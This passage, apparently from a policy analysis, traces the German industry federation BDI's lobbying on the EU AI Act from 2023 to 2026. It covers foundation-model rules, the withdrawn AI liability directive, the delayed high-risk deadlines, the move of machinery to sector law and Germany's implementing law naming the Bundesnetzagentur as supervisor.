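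Paris and Berlin had opposed the Spanish plan before the letter became public, and other companies had been lobbying them too, so the letter's timing is weak evidence that it caused the governments' position. *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Jascha Bareis, Verfassungsblog, 2023) attributes the three countries' stance to pressure from model developers such as Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral. The BDI may have reinforced a decision the governments had largely made.

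Many business groups took a similar line. DigitalEurope and 32 other digital associations backed the three governments (The Hindu, *Businesses, tech groups warn EU against over-regulating AI foundation models*). The European Round Table for Industry (2023), a forum of 60 company heads, made a comparable case to the Commission on 24 November. But the DIHK, whose chambers of commerce represent businesses of all sizes, wanted a moderate approach that neither fully released model developers from responsibility nor overregulated the start of the supply chain.

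### Dangers in the model itself

The DIHK's position fits the interests of companies that buy AI better. Bareis argued that the three-country plan would move the costs of compliance and liability from the largest AI companies to thousands of smaller firms and public agencies that adapt their models. Security gaps or biases in one model could spread to all the applications built on it. The objection is awkward for the BDI because many of the companies it represents are far more likely to adapt a model than to train one. If each must find the same flaw separately, the total cost could be much higher than if the model's maker tests for it once.

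Bareis overstated the case by saying the proposed codes had no sanctions mechanism. The governments provided for sanctions, but only after repeated breaches, which would have been late for a model already built into many products.

Other critics questioned the claim that the risks lie only in applications. An opinion piece in Le Monde (2023) warned that the models themselves could produce false information and take unwanted actions, leading to disinformation, fraud and cybersecurity accidents. Fraudsters and hackers decide for themselves how to use a model and will not assess the risks, so the company that trained it may be the last one able to reduce the danger.

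A developer can take some precautions without knowing who will use a model or for what. Bareis notes that the tiered plan included one of these, red-teaming before release, in which testers try to get round a model's safeguards. A developer could also leave material on cyberattacks out of the training data. Neither measure would stop every misuse, and the BDI was right that a model maker cannot do that. But the BDI went too far in claiming that the maker cannot address risks before it knows how the model will be used.

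### What the BDI got

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after 36 hours of talks, according to Taylor Wessing (2023). It included rules for large language models. Bitkom (2023) called the deal a political "shop-window" success at the expense of business and society, and thought the rules on generative AI went too far.

The final Act has two tiers for models, as the BDI and MEDEF had feared. All makers of general-purpose models must meet basic duties, with some relief for open-source models. Makers of models that pose a systemic risk must also test them and reduce the risk. The Act keeps codes in a weaker role than Germany, France and Italy had wanted, since companies use them to show that they comply with binding rules.

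The BDI did better on points where Parliament or the Council already agreed with it. Since its September paper mostly chose between existing proposals, a match with the final Act is poor evidence that its lobbying changed the outcome. The table shows the periods in the original Act, before its deadlines were changed.

| Issue | The BDI's demand in 2023 | The final Act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
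| Definition of AI | July, with the BDA: only systems that keep learning by themselves. September: learning capability and elements of autonomy, close to the OECD's definition | A definition based on the OECD's; a system may adapt after deployment but need not | July demand failed; September demand partly met |
| High-risk filter for Annex III uses | Exempt purely accessory systems, without making providers wait for a regulator's confirmation | Article 6(3) exempts some systems; providers document their own assessment and register the system | Largely met |
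| High-risk filter for products | Require a direct influence on the element that triggers third-party assessment | Article 6(1) has no such condition | Not met |
| Fundamental rights assessment | Delete or clarify it | Article 27 limits it mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | Largely met for manufacturers |
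| Copyright summary | Delete it | Article 53 requires a public summary of training content, including material not under copyright | Not met |
| Model duties | Place responsibility on whoever sets the purpose; limit model makers to sharing some information | Documentation and information duties for general-purpose models; testing and risk reduction for those with systemic risk | Mostly not met |
| Transition period | At least 36 months; in July, the BDI and BDA also suggested 48 for AI in products | 24 months for most rules, 36 for AI in Annex I products and 12 for model duties | Partly met |

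## The BDI's campaign to delay and narrow the AI Act, 2024 to 2026

Under the AI Act's original timetable, the rules for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. Between 2024 and 2026 the BDI tried to push back both dates and to take industrial products out of the Act. It also opposed a separate law on liability for harm caused by AI.

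Plöger was still on the board for the first part of this campaign, but she is not quoted in the liability paper of December 2024 or in the October 2025 comments on Germany's implementing law.

### The AI liability directive

The Commission had proposed an AI liability directive in September 2022 to help people who sue over harm caused by AI. Under the proposal, a court could order the provider or user of a high-risk system to hand over evidence. If the defendant refused, the court would presume that the defendant had breached its duty of care. Under certain conditions, the court would also presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. Defendants could rebut both presumptions.

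The BDI's *KI-Haftungsrichtlinie*, dated 4 December 2024, asked the EU to abandon the proposed AI Liability Directive. The BDI saw no legal gap, because the AI Act already required extensive documentation, a new Product Liability Directive covered software, and injured people could still sue under national law. It feared "fishing expeditions", in which claimants demand documents hoping to find something to sue over. It also expected cautious companies to apply the high-risk rules to systems that did not need them.

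The paper included a fallback position in case the talks continued. The BDI wanted the presumption of causation to apply only to high-risk AI. It also wanted claimants to have to show that their case was probable, whereas the draft required only plausibility. Companies that defied a disclosure order would, under the BDI's proposal, pay a fine but not face a presumption of fault.

The BDI was right that the two directives overlapped, since the Product Liability Directive has its own disclosure rules. But that directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data. It does not help when a faulty system wrongly denies someone a loan. That person has to prove fault under national law, and most of the evidence is in the company's files. The BDI pointed out that German courts can already require a defendant to explain facts the claimant cannot know, which helps claimants there somewhat.

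The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposed directive because it expected no agreement, and it later did so. The announcement came two months after the BDI's paper, but the directive had been in trouble for years and had many other opponents.

### More time for high-risk AI

In July 2025 the BDI gave the Commission *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook* (2025), a long list of proposals for cutting back EU digital law. It asked for a delay of at least 24 months to both groups of high-risk rules and to the duties on general-purpose models, which were due to start less than three weeks later. It also wanted transition periods tied to the availability of harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that companies can follow to be presumed compliant with the law. For EU digital laws in general, it suggested a "stop-the-clock" mechanism that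 would postpone or ease the rules until 36 months after standards were ready.

The missing standards were a real problem. The Act requires high-risk AI to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and without a standard each company has to work out for itself what that means. The BDI warned that many companies would postpone investment rather than do this. It also complained that national governments were slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the Act.

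In its Digital Omnibus on AI of November 2025, the Commission took up the idea of linking the deadlines to standards. The high-risk rules would start some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other aids were available, but no later than December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for Annex I products.

By February 2026 the BDI no longer wanted the date linked to standards. In *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published on 23 February, it demanded a fixed date, because the Commission could trigger its mechanism alone and companies could not plan around it. The BDI counted up to 35 harmonised standards that companies might need and estimated that each takes at least 12 months to put into practice. Under the Commission's plan, companies could have had only six months for Annex III systems. The change of position is understandable, because a link to standards does little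 for companies if they then have too little time to apply them.

The BDI repeated its demand for a 24-month delay and now asked for a matching delay for fines. It also wanted the EU to separate the new dates from the rest of the Omnibus and fast-track them, because it considered the normal procedure unlikely to finish before August 2026. The EU finished only six days before the old deadline, so companies had good reason to worry that they might have to comply with rules that were about to change.

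Legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo agrees with industry that the Act's requirements for high-risk AI are too demanding. But in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the delay had only given the EU more time.

The delay also has a lasting effect, because the Act largely exempts systems already on sale when the high-risk rules begin. A company that sells the first unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027, for example, could qualify. Each extra month of delay therefore exempts more products, some of them for years. Software that changes often will probably lose the exemption sooner than a machine that stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities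 must comply by August 2030 in any case.

### Double regulation

The BDI's other main demand was to take Annex I products out of the AI Act. The annex has two parts. The Act's high-risk rules apply directly, alongside product safety law, to products in Section A, which originally included machinery, lifts, toys and medical devices. Hardly any of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, and the EU is supposed to write corresponding AI requirements into each sector's own rules over time.

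The BDI's July 2025 paper contained two versions of the demand. One would exclude Annex I products from the AI Act and place any necessary AI rules in sector law. The other, which the BDI repeated in February 2026, would merge Annex I's two sections and treat every product as Section B does. The BDI added a condition that sector rules must never go beyond the AI Act, which would stop a regulator from setting stricter AI requirements for a particularly dangerous type of machine.

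A forklift truck shows where the two sets of duties meet. Under machinery law, its maker has to identify the hazards, design the truck to reduce them, keep technical documentation, write instructions and complete a conformity assessment before sale. Suppose that AI detects people in the truck's path and triggers the emergency brake. If the system counts as high-risk, the original AI Act also required the maker to:

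- manage the risks of the AI throughout its life, and check that the training data are suitable
- design the system to keep logs and to allow human oversight
- test its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- run a quality management system, monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents.

The AI Act and machinery law overlap most in risk management, documentation and conformity assessment. Under machinery law, a maker already has to consider what happens if the brake fails, whatever the cause. The law is less specific about training images, and the brake may fail because those images didn't include people crouching or partly hidden behind boxes.

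The AI Act already let companies limit the duplication, for example by including the AI checks in their existing risk and quality management systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final version of the Omnibus, says that the AI Act complements product law "without duplicating" it, but a few paragraphs later says that applying it together with the Machinery Regulation "might lead to overlaps". Both statements can be true, because the two laws deal with partly different dangers but may still require a company to follow two sets of standards and find a testing body authorised under both.

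The BDI had a good point about the testing bodies. It said those for machinery and medical devices were already at capacity, so a second authorisation process could delay products that were otherwise ready for sale. Its argument about risk was weaker. In July 2025 it said Annex I products posed some of the lowest risks to fundamental rights under the Act, and that their obligations were therefore disproportionate. This argument leaves out the risk of injury.

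The cost of the duplication is unclear. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in additional compliance costs per system for certain high-risk AI. Mills does not give the method behind the estimate, and the range does not separate out work that product law already requires. The BDI's February paper does not estimate the burden in euros.

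### Models and the definition of AI

The BDI also objected to the threshold for classifying a general-purpose model as a systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. In both papers the BDI called the current thresholds "arbitrary numbers" and asked for ones that were "more flexible and based on actual risk". It did not explicitly ask for a higher number.

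Computing power is a crude measure of danger, and a developer may be able to build a dangerous model with less of it. But the developer can calculate the figure before release, whereas "actual risk" becomes clear only after the testing that the threshold is meant to trigger. The Act already allows a developer to argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can add models below it. The recitals of the European Union's final text, which explain its changes, mention no new threshold.

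In 2023, the BDI wanted the main duties to fall on whoever decides a finished system's purpose. Its position had changed by July 2025, when it warned against inappropriately shifting responsibility from model providers to the companies that adapt and use their models.

The BDI was less flexible about the definition of AI. In February 2026 it asked the EU to make adaptivity an essential characteristic of an AI system. This resembled its failed demand of July 2023 that only systems that keep learning should count, but the new version also covered systems that adjust their behaviour in response to new data. The legislators did not change the definition.

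### From Merz's promise to the deal of May 2026

Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised at the opening of the Hannover Messe on 19 April 2026 to push for lighter EU rules on AI and, "where possible, to exempt industrial AI from the current regulatory straightjacket", according to Reuters' *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation* (2026). The German technology site heise, in *Chancellor Merz*, described the promise as meeting demands from industry.

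The talks between Parliament and Council collapsed at the end of that month over how to treat high-risk AI in products that sector law already covers. Glismann and Köver (2026) reported this in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* for the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org.

By 6 May, the BDI had published a statement on the negotiations by Lösch, its deputy director general, on its website. Lösch wanted "no parallel documentation or conformity obligations" for AI in physical systems, and asked in particular for applications under machinery law to be removed from the scope of the AI Act. This request was narrower than the February paper, which had proposed the change for every product in Section A. Lösch also warned the negotiators not to turn the longer transition periods into "a political pressure tool".

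The negotiators reached a deal that night. They moved machinery to Section B and left the other products in Section A. The German occupational safety body KAN writes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. The European Parliament reports that it approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council approved it on 29 June, and the law took effect on 27 July.

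Merz and the BDI thus got a partial exemption for one large sector. The Commission must now write AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, detailed rules that it adopts itself but that Parliament or the Council can block. These must reflect most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data, logs, human oversight and incident reports, and must apply by 2 August 2028. Machine makers will have one law to follow, but it should contain much of what the AI Act would have required of them.

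Trade unions doubt that all of it will survive the move. Ståhl and Romani (2026) present the European Trade Union Confederation's case in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, using the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. They argue that the change creates an avoidable risk because the Act already had ways to prevent duplication. Manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that a standard cannot create a protection the law does not guarantee.

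They also complain of a gap until August 2028. Most of that gap comes from the general delay, since makers of lifts and medical devices don't have to meet the high-risk rules before then either. But the rules for medical devices will start on the set date even if the Commission runs late, while those for machinery depend on the Commission finishing its work and on neither Parliament nor Council blocking it.

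The unions have another reason for concern because the list of requirements that the Commission must transfer omits Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI at work. National labour law may fill some of that gap, but protection would then vary by country.

The consumer organisation BEUC also opposed the exemption. According to Glismann and Köver, it objected that machines would no longer be under AI supervision even though people could be hurt when they fail. BEUC also saw a clause that lets the Commission later limit the Act's requirements for other products as a back door to further deregulation. The final text allows the Commission to use this power only where product law gives equal or better protection, and only if the overall level of protection is not lowered. The clause's effect will depend largely on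 how the Commission judges "equal", and it has until 2 August 2027 to decide.

The legislators also narrowed the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce danger, which excludes software meant solely for convenience or better performance. A part can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, so the forklift's brake is still covered under both tests.

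### What applies in December 2026

The new dates for high-risk AI are fixed, as the BDI wanted, but they delay the rules by 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for products, well short of the 24 months it sought. Companies have 40 months to prepare for the Annex III rules and 48 for the product rules, counted from the Act's entry into force in August 2024. Both periods are longer than the 36-month minimum the BDI demanded in 2023.

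| Rules | Original start | Start under the amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| First set of bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those on the market before August |
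| High-risk AI: Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI: Section A products except machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI: machinery | 2 August 2027, under the AI Act | By 2 August 2028, under the Machinery Regulation |

The BDI lost on several smaller points. It had wanted the marking rules delayed by 12 months for both new and existing systems. The Commission had proposed six months for existing systems, and the legislators cut that to four. They kept a new set of codes for authorising testing bodies, which the BDI considered needlessly complicated. They also kept, in simplified form, the duty to register systems that a provider has assessed as not high-risk under Article 6(3), though the BDI had backed the Commission's plan to abolish that duty.

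### Germany's implementing law

The AI Act applies directly in every EU country, but each government had to name the authorities that enforce it by August 2025. Germany's digital ministry did not publish its draft law until September. The draft proposed the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates energy, telecommunications and other networks, as the main supervisor.

The BDI supported this as a short-term solution. In its comments of 10 October, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU)2024/1689* (2025), it wanted a new digital authority under the ministry, with its own budget, to take over later. Sector regulators would keep their existing responsibilities. For areas that affect fundamental rights, the BDI preferred an independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur to the data protection authorities, which it said had no experience of product regulation and had not proved friendly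 to innovation.

The BDI commented again on 13 March 2026, after Plöger had left, in *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU)2024/1689* (2026). It no longer mentioned a new authority and asked the government to develop the expertise at the Bundesnetzagentur permanently. Its lobby register entry, *Zügige Umsetzung des Durchführungsgesetzes der KI-Verordnung vorantreiben* (2025), still listed the new authority as an aim in June 2026, so the BDI may have dropped that aim only for this bill.

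The BDI's view of enforcement became more defensive. In October it said that supervisors should not only impose penalties, and in March it said that penalties should be a secondary task. Both times it criticised the power of authorities to classify a system as high-risk against the maker's own assessment. The AI Act grants this power, which is needed because companies decide for themselves whether Article 6(3) exempts their systems, and somebody has to be able to correct a wrong decision.

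The BDI also wanted an expert council through which industry could advise the supervisors, and a guarantee that German companies would not face stricter checks than competitors elsewhere in the EU. Its warning about fragmentation was reasonable, because under the government's bill the federal states would supervise AI used by their own public bodies, which could lead to up to 16 interpretations of the same rule.

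The Bundestag scheduled its vote for 11 June 2026 (Hausding, *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026), and ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) reported the next day that the law had passed. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, had cleared it by 10 July, when the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical testing companies, welcomed the decision. The association largely agreed with the BDI on this issue. Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026) reported that it liked the concentration of supervision at the Bundesnetzagentur and wanted the agency to build up market surveillance and the authorisation of testing bodies quickly.

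The law has been in force since 29 July 2026, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026). It assigns responsibilities, promotes innovation and sets fines for breaches of the AI Act. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced the same day that it was starting its central role immediately, almost a year after the EU's deadline for naming the authorities.
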